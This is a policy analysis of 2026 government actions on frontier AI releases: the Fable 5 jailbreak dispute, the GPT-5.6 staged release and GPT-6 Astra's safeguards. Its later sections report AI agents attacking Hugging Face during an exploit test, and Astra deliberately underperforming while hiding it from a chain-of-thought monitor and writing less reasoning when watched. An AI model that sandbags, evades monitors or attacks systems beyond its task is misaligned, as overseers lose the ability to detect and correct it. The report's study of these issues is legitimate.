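Lutnick did not defend the order in his letter of 12 June, so the government's case comes mostly from unnamed officials and David Sacks, an adviser to Trump. Sacks wrote on X that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak and that Amodei had refused to either fix it or withdraw the model. He claimed, in a passage quoted by Rozenshtein, that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". A White House official called the order "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", in a remark quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

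Administration officials told Fox Business that the workaround gave access to Mythos's full hacking abilities. If they were right, the public had a tool that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release, and waiting for a full investigation could have been reckless. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless describes the view that the cautious course is to stop the exports first and judge the technical merits later.

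There was also a reason for secrecy, since publicly describing a working jailbreak could have helped attackers. But that does not explain why officials gave Anthropic so few details, because its engineers had to understand the fault to fix it.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic replied that the technique was essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In its first statement, it said the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. It later found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its own small model Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one demonstration of an exploit.

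Some outside experts agreed. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with it. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions people ask when defending a system. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the White House to lift the restrictions.

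If attackers could get the same help elsewhere, this release would add almost no harm, as in the worked example. But Anthropic's comparison covered only the flaws in Amazon's report. It didn't rule out that the technique would work on harder targets, where a more capable model might succeed and Haiku 4.5 would not. Anthropic says the technique reached only the safety margin, but neither side has published the report. Tests on harder targets could have helped settle the question, but the officials did not want to leave the model online during the tests.

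Anthropic also argued that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments", because every developer's safeguards have such weaknesses. An administration official answered, in effect, that other models did not reach the level of Mythos. It is reasonable to worry more about a jailbreak when the model is more capable, but that answer gives no reason to expect that any future model at the Mythos level could meet the government's standard. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials were demanding guardrails nobody could bypass, which many experts think is currently impossible.

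### Other possible motives

The jailbreak does not fully explain the order, because the order also covered Mythos 5. Glasswing partners already had permission to use Mythos 5's hacking abilities, so they did not need to get past Fable 5's safeguards.

Concern about foreign access fits the order better. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cited one unnamed source who said officials suspected a China-linked group had reached Mythos. Anthropic said officials did not mention this in the talks about the jailbreak and the export controls. According to the Washington Post, as summarised by Herrera and Nolan, the government had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. The Post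 also reported that the NSA had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

If these reports are accurate, officials gave Amodei the jailbreak as their reason for stopping the release, but some of them had another reason that they did not tell him. He could therefore have won the argument about the jailbreak without changing their decision.

Critics also suspected that the government was taking revenge on Anthropic, which was suing the Pentagon for designating it a supply chain risk. According to Fortune (2026), Trump had described the company as "leftwing nut jobs" during that dispute. After the export controls took effect, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wrote that events kept proving the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Sacks denied any connection between the dispute and the controls. Two weeks later, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6,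 which is some evidence that its concerns went beyond one company.

### Amazon's conflicting roles

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. It also supplied Anthropic with computing power, offered Anthropic's models to its cloud customers, and was one of the first Glasswing partners. A shutdown threatened Amazon's investment and cloud business, so its warning was more credible than the same warning from a competitor. Amazon's willingness to give the warning despite these interests is evidence that it took the finding seriously, but not that Fable 5 was as dangerous as officials thought.

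Jassy may not have wanted an order against Anthropic. According to Herrera and Nolan, he told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all leading models, not only Anthropic's. Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether he expected export controls, but thought he almost certainly knew about the tension between Anthropic and the administration. Amazon then stepped back from the negotiations. One of its engineers said colleagues were joking that the company had "snitched". Its spokesperson said only that governments often ask for its advice on security.

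Jassy's position also affected how quickly the government acted. The commerce secretary sent Anthropic an order within about a day of Jassy's call with the treasury secretary. An independent researcher with the same finding would probably have sent it to Anthropic and waited for a reply. Officials had good reason to listen to a major cloud company, but they heard a summary from its chief executive before Anthropic's engineers could discuss the evidence with them.

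### The negotiations

Anthropic sent several of its most senior security researchers to Washington that weekend. Quartz and Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* name many of the people involved in the early talks.

| Date | Events |
|---|---|
| 13–14 June | Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, and Sarah Heck, its policy chief, speak with Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. |
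| 15 June | Senior Anthropic officials meet Cairncross, Kessler and CAISI's director, Chris Fall. |
| 16 June | The first talks end without agreement. Bloomberg publishes Lutnick's letter. |
| 17 June | Trump and Amodei attend the same discussion at the G7 summit in France. |
| 18 June | Politico reports that the two sides are working on a deal. |
| 26 June | The government approves access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. |
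| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls on both models. |
| 1 July | Anthropic makes Fable 5 available again worldwide. |

A US official told Axios that Anthropic's engineers first tried to show that they had already solved the problem. CAISI and the NSA rejected Anthropic's changes as inadequate, and the company made more. The agency heads then gave their approval one by one.

The main technical change was a new classifier. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, and that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also refuses harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, their assessment of the old safeguards weakens the case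 for an emergency order, although safeguards that are strong overall can still have a gap that testers want closed.

When the classifier blocks a request, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic had found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities. The change may therefore have done little to stop anyone from getting the examples in Amazon's report. The change would have been more useful if the technique could also unlock abilities that only Fable 5 had, as the government feared.

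### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic published four undertakings to the government along with the news that the controls had ended:

- **Early access.** Before broadly releasing a model that significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, it will let designated agencies test both the model and its safeguards. Its own staff will help them.
- **Information sharing.** It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify officials, and share its new safeguards for testing. Officials will also see its reports on threats before the public does.
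- **Joint research.** It will create teams to work on the government's priorities and provide computing power for official tests and research.
- **A common standard.** It will work with the government and other companies on voluntary security and testing standards for frontier models.

Some of the undertakings extended work Anthropic had already been doing with the government for nearly two years. The undertakings do not give officials a right to block a release, and Anthropic did not say how long officials would have for testing. Only the second undertaking deals directly with jailbreaks like Amazon's, and computing power for government research, for example, would not have made Fable 5 any safer that June.

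Lutnick briefly explained the decision to lift the order in a letter quoted by the BBC and reproduced in ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. He wrote that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks". He later said publicly that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Congress had not given the department a general power to approve AI models.

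### Why the order ended

The technical work is the best evidence that technical concerns mattered, because a purely political punishment would not have required line-by-line discussions of how the model behaved. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks said on 13 June that the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic patched the jailbreak. Specialists then rejected one set of changes and accepted another, and the restriction ended.

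Officials also had their own reasons to want control of the process. Bessent had led the response to Mythos and played a large part in the June executive order. Semafor reports that officials then told CAISI, which is part of Lutnick's department, to stop similar testing while they implemented the order. When Trump put Lutnick in charge of the dispute with Anthropic, CAISI's director was soon involved again. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes influence over AI policy spreading to a wider group of officials as Sacks stepped back. This rivalry might have affected who negotiated and how quickly, but none of these reports shows that it decided the terms.

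Business leaders were competing for Trump's attention too. At the G7 summit, Altman sat beside the president while Amodei sat across the room. The seating is poor evidence about the order, and Axios reports that OpenAI had no visibility into the talks between Anthropic and the White House. In this dispute, Jassy's call is the only well-documented case of a business leader influencing what the government did. One official told Axios that Anthropic eventually understood it had to be "on the same side as the government", which suggests that both the company's attitude and its classifier mattered.

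The order was beginning to hurt the government as well. It had cut off UK AISI while the institute was testing the models. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, told Axios (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026) that removing America's best models from foreign use undermined the administration's own programme to export American AI. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, wrote that the decision hurt cyber defenders and angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which made a long dispute hard to sustain.

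By the end of June, Anthropic had better safeguards against the reported technique and had made new promises, and the government had more reason to settle. The public record doesn't show whether the classifier alone would have been enough. Anthropic argued on the first day that weaker models could do the same thing, but this seems to have had little effect. Officials neither accepted the argument nor published evidence against it.

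### A scale for judging jailbreaks

The trouble arose partly because nobody had agreed beforehand on how serious a jailbreak had to be before a developer or government should act. Anthropic began drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and proposed four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | It speeds up the work of experts considerably |
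| Breadth | It works for a narrow task | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second attempt |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | People can easily find it online |

Anthropic has not said how to combine the scores, and the method could change the result. Adding them, for example, could rank a harmless technique as more serious than a dangerous one. Suppose each criterion runs from 0 to 3. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique might score 0 for capability gain and 1 for breadth. It might score 3 each for ease and discoverability, because it took only a simple request that Anthropic had described in public, for a total of 7 out of 12. A difficult, little-known jailbreak that helped experts attack a power grid might score 3 for capability gain and 1 for each of the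 other criteria, for a total of 6.

Multiplying the scores avoids this. Amazon's technique then scores 0 × 1 × 3 × 3 = 0, and the attack on the grid scores 3 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 3. If the government was right that the technique unlocked the full abilities of Mythos, the technique's capability gain would be 3 and its product at least 27. The two sides could then see that they mainly disagreed about capability gain, and could design a test to measure it.

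The draft also gives little guidance on what should follow from a score. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate banks or power grids, Anthropic promises to start putting temporary defences in place as soon as it confirms the severity. The draft does not specify what score would justify withdrawing a model or should lead a government to intervene. Because the companies drafting the scale would have their own models judged by it, somebody independent would need to check the scores.

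### The order and the five questions

The government had no published criteria for stopping a release over a jailbreak. It had known about the launch and, by Anthropic's account, had not objected. An unnamed official told Axios only after the order that any model at the Mythos level or above would have to go through the administration. Lutnick published no technical reasons when he imposed the order, and his explanation for ending it was too general for outsiders to check.

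Anthropic had only a few hours on 12 June to reply, and it had to do so without the written evidence. It had much better access afterwards. Users, foreign partners and outside experts had to rely on open letters, the press or a lawsuit. The government changed its decision after Anthropic altered the model and offered further cooperation. Nothing public shows that officials would have lifted the order if Anthropic had only proved that the original model was safe enough.

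No procedure bound the government when following it would have been to its disadvantage. To their credit, officials restored the models of a company many of them disliked, but no rule required them to do so by any date. One person told Axios that the result was a "de-facto licensing regime", because companies would now be afraid to cross the White House.

Amodei had argued earlier that month for a government power to block dangerous models, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein thinks Congress would have to set the standards and the process. Such a law could still allow emergency orders. For instance, an order could lapse after ten days unless the department gave its evidence to the developer and to an independent reviewer outside the administration, and the reviewer found that the model added a serious risk. Lutnick could then still have stopped Fable 5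 on the Friday night, but he would have needed the reviewer's finding by 22 June to keep the order in force.

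## GPT-5.6 in June 2026: a release staggered at the government's request

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, President Trump signed an executive order that offered AI developers a voluntary review of their most capable models. OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6 before the government had worked out how the review would operate. Officials asked the company to begin with a small group of customers, and it agreed but objected publicly. No public account describes a threat against OpenAI, but the government had just taken Anthropic's best models off the market.

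### The order of 2 June

The White House had planned a signing ceremony for an AI executive order on 21 May. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that it abruptly postponed the ceremony after inviting top AI executives. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, by the law firm Taft, attributes the delay to concerns that the order could hinder American competitiveness, but does not name anyone who raised them. The order Trump signed in June gave the government 30 days to review a model, down from 90 in the postponed draft. Reports cited in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* suggest that an even earlier draft would have made the review compulsory.

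The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets out the review in four steps:

1. The NSA and other agencies develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building is covered.
3. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
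4. The developer and the government work together to choose which partners get the model early.

The order's 30-day period comes before the release to partners, though news reports often described it as a wait before public release. The order doesn't limit how long the partners may have the model to themselves, so a developer could follow every step and still be unable to tell its other customers when to expect the model. The tests also cover only hacking, so a model that was dangerous for another reason, such as its knowledge of biology, might not qualify for review.

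Under one clause, this part of the order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, where preclearance means official approval before a launch. The clause creates no power to block a release, but the order leaves agencies' existing powers in place. The Commerce Department used one of them, export controls, against Anthropic ten days later. Under another clause, the order gives nobody enforceable rights against the government, so a developer could not rely on it to sue if officials kept a model for 60 days.

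### How a voluntary scheme can bind

A company that stays out of the scheme pays no fine. But *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, warns that staying out may make it harder to win government contracts or to be chosen as a trusted partner for other developers' models. The law firm Ropes & Gray adds that a voluntary practice tends to become the standard of care once most of an industry follows it. If a developer skipped the review and criminals then used its model in a serious attack, customers and courts would ask why it had been less careful than its competitors.

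Classified criteria add to the pressure. Ropes & Gray notes that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold, and that the public cannot comment on the criteria as it usually can on federal standards. A cautious company would have to ask the government about any model that might be near the threshold.

Officials can also use the choice of partners to help or hurt particular companies. Tom's Hardware quoted Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warning that this could "open the door to potential weaponization" against firms in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already in such a conflict over its Pentagon designation.

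The government had tried to influence which customers got access before it had any scheme. That spring, according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, Anthropic had shared Mythos Preview with 50 organisations and wanted to add 70 more. The White House opposed the plan, citing national security but also doubting that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing Mythos users and the government. The second concern was more about the government's interests as a customer than about the model's danger.

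### What Altman told staff and the public

On Wednesday 24 June, Altman told employees that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to two people familiar with the matter cited by The Information. One of them said Altman had called this the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible. In a memo the next day, Altman wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". He hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later.

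OpenAI announced the preview on Friday. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that the government approved around 20 organisations and that OpenAI did not name them. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government. Sharing a list gives officials much less control than letting them approve each name. Altman's public complaint that the government was picking the customers is more consistent with his memo than with the announcement.

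OpenAI objected that such a process keeps the best tools from businesses, foreign partners and people who defend computer systems, and said it should not become "the long-term default". It said it was complying anyway because it expected the preview to lead to a broad release within weeks, and because it was working with the administration on the framework that the June order required, which it hoped would make future releases more predictable.

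Some employees worried that the government's treatment of Anthropic might keep OpenAI from launching models on schedule, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Mint. Altman reportedly told staff that they needed to work with officials on safety and restrictions even where the company disagreed. Companies did not know whom in government to brief, what technical information to provide, or how far ahead of a launch to do it. Anthropic said it had notified the government of Fable 5 several times, so a developer could reasonably doubt that giving notice was enough.

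### The evidence behind the request

Officials published no test results or explanation. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came out of conversations with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The cyber office's involvement suggests that officials were worried about hacking.

OpenAI's own results gave some support to that worry. Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, matched Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had thought too dangerous for general release in April, on one test of exploiting software flaws while generating about a third as much text. But although Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI therefore placed it below the Critical threshold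 for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework. The company also reported that its automated searches for universal jailbreaks used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, of computing on a single A100 chip.

In the same announcement, OpenAI gave its own reasons for a phased release, saying that tests cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools, and that Sol was a large step beyond earlier models. OpenAI might therefore have begun with a limited release even if the government had not asked, although probably not with a list that officials had to approve.

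The restriction also applied to the two cheaper models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI described Terra as competitive with GPT-5.5, an earlier model. If Terra and GPT-5.5 were equally good at hacking, holding Terra back would have prevented little harm. But OpenAI reported that all three new models did much better on another hacking test when they reasoned for longer. There may have been a good case for restricting Terra and Luna, but no official made it publicly.

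### What each side could do without agreement

OpenAI was legally free to launch, but the Commerce Department could then have sent it the same kind of letter it sent Anthropic. The order to Anthropic had already made such a threat credible, in Elster's sense, so officials did not need to threaten OpenAI when they asked for the preview.

A rough calculation shows why OpenAI might have agreed even if it thought an order unlikely. The preview delayed general release by 13 days. If an order would have taken GPT-5.6 off the market for 19 days, as it did Fable 5, refusing would have been the worse choice only if the chance of an order was above 13 ÷ 19, or about 68%. But when Altman spoke to staff, the restrictions on Anthropic had lasted 12 days and had no end date. If OpenAI feared a 60-day shutdown, the break-even chance was only 13 ÷ 60, or about 22%. This treats all lost days as equally harmful,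 but a sudden shutdown would probably do more harm per day than a delay, because customers would already depend on the model, while the preview still allowed some sales.

The government had reasons to avoid another order. The first had drawn criticism at home and abroad, and a customer had sued over it. Officials also needed developers to volunteer for the review that Trump had just established. This gave OpenAI some bargaining power, which may help explain why officials accepted a preview that OpenAI expected to last only a couple of weeks.

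OpenAI may have agreed because it feared an order, but it had other possible motives. It had already submitted models to CAISI, as the Commerce Department's testing centre was then called, and it wanted a say in the new framework. Still, agreeing put it at a commercial disadvantage. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, so for the eight days before GPT-5.6 went on general release, Anthropic could sell its best public model while OpenAI could not.

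### Why the restriction ended

On 7 July Axios reported, citing one person familiar with the matter, that the Commerce Department had approved a broad launch. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and OpenAI, the White House and the department did not immediately respond to questions (*OpenAI gets US approval for broad GPT-5.6 rollout, Axios reports*). All three models went on general release on 9 July.

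Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*, summarising an Axios account, says that CAISI ran additional tests and that OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. If so, technical evidence was at least part of the discussion. But these reports do not mention any flaw that the tests found or any change that OpenAI made in response, whereas in Anthropic's case outsiders could at least point to a new classifier.

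The release came almost exactly when Altman had hoped. The tests may have gone as well as OpenAI expected, or the two sides may have settled on a rough schedule that only an alarming result would have changed. Journalists wrote of "approval" and "permission", although five weeks earlier the president had disclaimed any preclearance requirement.

### A testing centre on the edge of the decision

CAISI seemed the obvious body to judge a model like GPT-5.6. In May 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It was already working with OpenAI and Anthropic, and had completed more than 40 evaluations. Its staff included Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's model alignment work.

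Yet Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes CAISI as "only peripherally involved" in the decisions on both Anthropic's models and GPT-5.6. This is hard to reconcile with the report that CAISI tested GPT-5.6 before the restriction ended, unless testing gave it little say over the release. Reportedly, White House offices made the request and the Commerce Department gave the approval. Transformer also notes that nobody in the federal government or at the leading AI companies is legally required to listen to CAISI.

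The administration had weakened the centre that year. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. Transformer reports that people attributed the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Officials could reasonably have decided not to hire him because he would be in charge of testing his former employer and its competitors, but that concern existed before they appointed him. In May the Commerce Department took down the part of its website that described the three new agreements and gave no explanation.

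In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Gizmodo article appeared in the week Fable 5 was launched. The ban deprived outsiders of a source of independent evidence just before the government intervened in two releases. Publishing some results might help attackers, but UK AISI had managed to publish useful findings on Mythos Preview.

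Sources differ on how much larger the British institute's budget is than the American centre's. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts the British budget at about eight times the American centre's regular $10 million. Transformer counts about $15 million for the American centre, including half of a $10 million government loan spread over two years, and puts British funding at almost six times that. Both comparisons imply that UK AISI receives roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

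| | American centre | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Power to block a release | None | None |
| Staff | Less than a third of UK AISI's | More than three times as many |
| Influence in government | Peripheral to the June decisions, according to Transformer | Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with the national cybersecurity agency |
| Vulnerabilities credited to it in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card | None | Several |

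The system card is imperfect evidence that the British testers did better work, since CAISI may have reported problems that OpenAI could not or did not publish. But the comparison shows that a testing body can have influence without the power to stop a launch. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill in Congress, would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Transformer that the bill would let CAISI do slightly more of what it already does.

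By autumn, Burns's successor had also resigned, and the head of the centre's parent institute was doubling as the centre's acting director. The centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump had ordered agencies on 29 September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains.

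In November the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story relied on two unnamed former officials, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics feared political staff could alter or suppress findings, while others thought a closer connection to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, and the centre did lack influence. But without published assessments, outsiders could not tell whether decision-makers had followed, ignored or changed its advice.

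### A finished framework that nobody outside can read

The June order gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary framework. They met the deadline, a White House official told Semafor (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). The White House briefed companies on 4 August. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among those present. It describes the document as a draft and says it was unclear whether it was final.

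Semafor also reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the briefing, although the order told officials to design the framework "with AI developers". OpenAI had accepted the June preview while it was helping to develop this framework. It may have contributed ideas earlier, but if the report is right, it had little chance to check whether officials had used them.

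The White House does not plan to publish the framework, according to three unnamed sources in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). People expected it to resemble the reviews already under way and to set confidentiality, security and intellectual property rules that apply while the government has access to a model. The public does not know what level of ability triggers a review, how officials choose trusted partners, or whether foreign governments can qualify.

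A good argument for keeping the tests secret is that publishing them could show attackers which abilities matter most and let developers train their models to get the desired score. The order classifies only the testing process, so the government could still publish the time limits, the rules for choosing partners and the way a company can challenge a decision. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling", according to Forlini. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, quoted in the institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, objected that the public can't judge the tests or see who is shaping the framework.

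Secrecy also favours the companies that have seen the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published and that developers of open-source models had largely missed the preview. Nvidia, whose chief executive supports open-source AI, did attend. Testing before release matters most for downloadable weights, so the absence of many of the people who publish them is a serious gap.

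The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The public does not know which models, if any, have gone through it. At the end of September, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that put more emphasis on the companies policing themselves. The accord did not cancel the June order, but it made the framework's future role harder to predict.

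### Reasons that officials kept to themselves

OpenAI published the only criteria for releasing GPT-5.6, and it judged that the model stayed below the level at which those criteria would have ruled out a launch. The government's tests are classified and were not due until August. OpenAI explained the preview and its objections to it, but officials did not give their reasons, so the public could only infer them from the names of the offices involved.

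OpenAI had a better chance to respond than Anthropic because the talks began before the launch and its experts could answer technical questions. OpenAI's other customers could do little except wait, and foreign partners could not find out what would qualify them for access. The answers OpenAI gave in Washington may have helped to end the restriction, but without a stated standard, outsiders cannot tell whether a different test result would have changed how long it lasted.

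OpenAI gave up 13 days of general sales under the arrangement. The answer to the fifth question is still not yes, because no rule required OpenAI to give up those sales and it had a strong incentive to avoid something worse. The officials accepted no comparable limit on themselves. They could ask for a preview without showing that the model met a threshold. Even the June order, which mentions 30 days, gives a company no right to demand its model's release once that period ends.

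## GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra: a limited release and a cancelled one

OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6 below its Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, crossed that threshold, but the company began releasing it on 3 September 2026, while limiting who could use its strongest hacking abilities. On 28 September OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, a more capable successor, because of how it behaved in tests.

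### The breach that slowed development

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while working on ExploitGym, a test that required them to turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI then paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or reach the internet, and resumed them one by one under tighter controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the breach and early results from Astra as reasons for slowing down.

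| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI announced or did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical for cyberattacks, and paused internal work on Astra that lacked new security controls |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on models meant for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
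| 1 September | Said Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release |
| 3 September | Began the release and published the system card |

Astra was not involved in the attack, but the pause covered some of its training, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirms that the company delayed parts of the model's development and release. OpenAI also began monitoring all training and tests in which its strongest models use tools. Before July, it had focused its monitoring on internal coding agents and the training runs it considered riskiest. The expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers.

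OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the breach. If so, its models were more dangerous inside the company than they would have been when used by customers, and a process that focuses on the launch date will miss much of the risk.

### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

A model is Critical for cyberattacks if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks of every severity without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

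OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company's experts tested Astra's ability to attack software. They gave it the source code of a widely used browser and some standard tools, but no advice. In 29 hours, it built an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox, the barrier that stops a web page from controlling the computer. The experts then realised that the version they had supplied lacked some of the public release's protections, and Astra adapted its attack to that release in another 12 hours. In a separate test, it took less than 12 hours to get from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system.

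Tests by Irregular, an outside security company, had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it did not succeed against any fully hardened target, and it solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI could have cited these results to keep Astra at High, a rating for which its framework doesn't mention halting development. It chose the stricter rating, which is evidence that it applied the threshold seriously.

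### What the framework required

The 2025 framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical cyber model until it had "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". OpenAI gave examples of suitable safeguards only for High models, and wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had noted that the company had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

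In August, OpenAI continued some training and testing of Astra under the new controls but put much of the other work on hold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the framework. Two weeks later, *Path to Astra* still used the 2025 thresholds and did not mention a new version.

In OpenAI's defence, it announced only on 1 September that Astra had reached the threshold, and by then it had adopted requirements for isolating, encrypting and monitoring such models. When a model looked likely to cross a threshold but had not yet done so, the framework required OpenAI to start work on safeguards, which it did. Anthropic's 2025 policy was stricter in such cases. OpenAI's framework also did not require it to publish the Critical standard, and OpenAI had said that it expected an update, which is a weaker commitment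 than promising one.

Nobody outside OpenAI can identify the standard that the safeguards had to meet. *Path to Astra* has a short section saying that safeguards for Critical models must "robustly prevent" people from using the model for serious attacks, and must rapidly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes by itself. It does not specify how robust or how rapid the safeguards must be. OpenAI also worked out these requirements while it had a valuable model waiting for release. On the plainest reading of the rule, the company should have settled the standard before continuing development, so the release met the framework only under a different reading.

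### What customers could use

OpenAI restricted access to Astra's abilities as well as to the model itself. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for most advanced security work. Access would then expand through Daybreak Blue, a programme for people who defend computer systems.

In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write code demonstrating that a flaw could be exploited when it had ordinary safeguards, and 92% with Daybreak Blue access. Defenders use such code to decide which flaws to fix first, but an attacker could use it too. This kind of staged release works only if the safeguards hold, because ordinary customers use the same underlying model.

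Some evidence suggested that the safeguards would withstand jailbreaks. On OpenAI's set of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four private testing companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI found new jailbreaks through its own automated searches and then tried to block them.

A separate monitor checks Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding its instructions, and can pause or end a task. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that false alarms could interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. The monitor runs alongside the model and doesn't approve each action in advance, so harm could occur before it intervenes, as OpenAI acknowledged.

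### A model that is harder to monitor

OpenAI admitted in its *Safety overview* (2026), published at launch, that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. The company's monitors rely partly on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts, and Astra has more control over what it writes there. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, a monitor that saw only its reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate errors. The same kind of monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

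Because OpenAI had told Astra to deceive the monitor, this result measures its ability to do so and does not show that it would unprompted. In a more worrying experiment, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a planted target and told it only that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Astra then wrote much less, and some of its successful attacks involved no written reasoning. A monitor that could also see the model's actions caught all of these attacks.

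Under the framework, if OpenAI discovers that a High or Critical model can undermine its safeguards, the company's argument for those safeguards must hold up despite that ability. OpenAI answered that it had found no sign of Astra hiding complex reasoning inside ordinary text, so evasion was probably limited to simpler tasks. It also argued that Astra was less likely to break rules. The second claim mattered a great deal because better behaviour had to make up for weaker monitoring.

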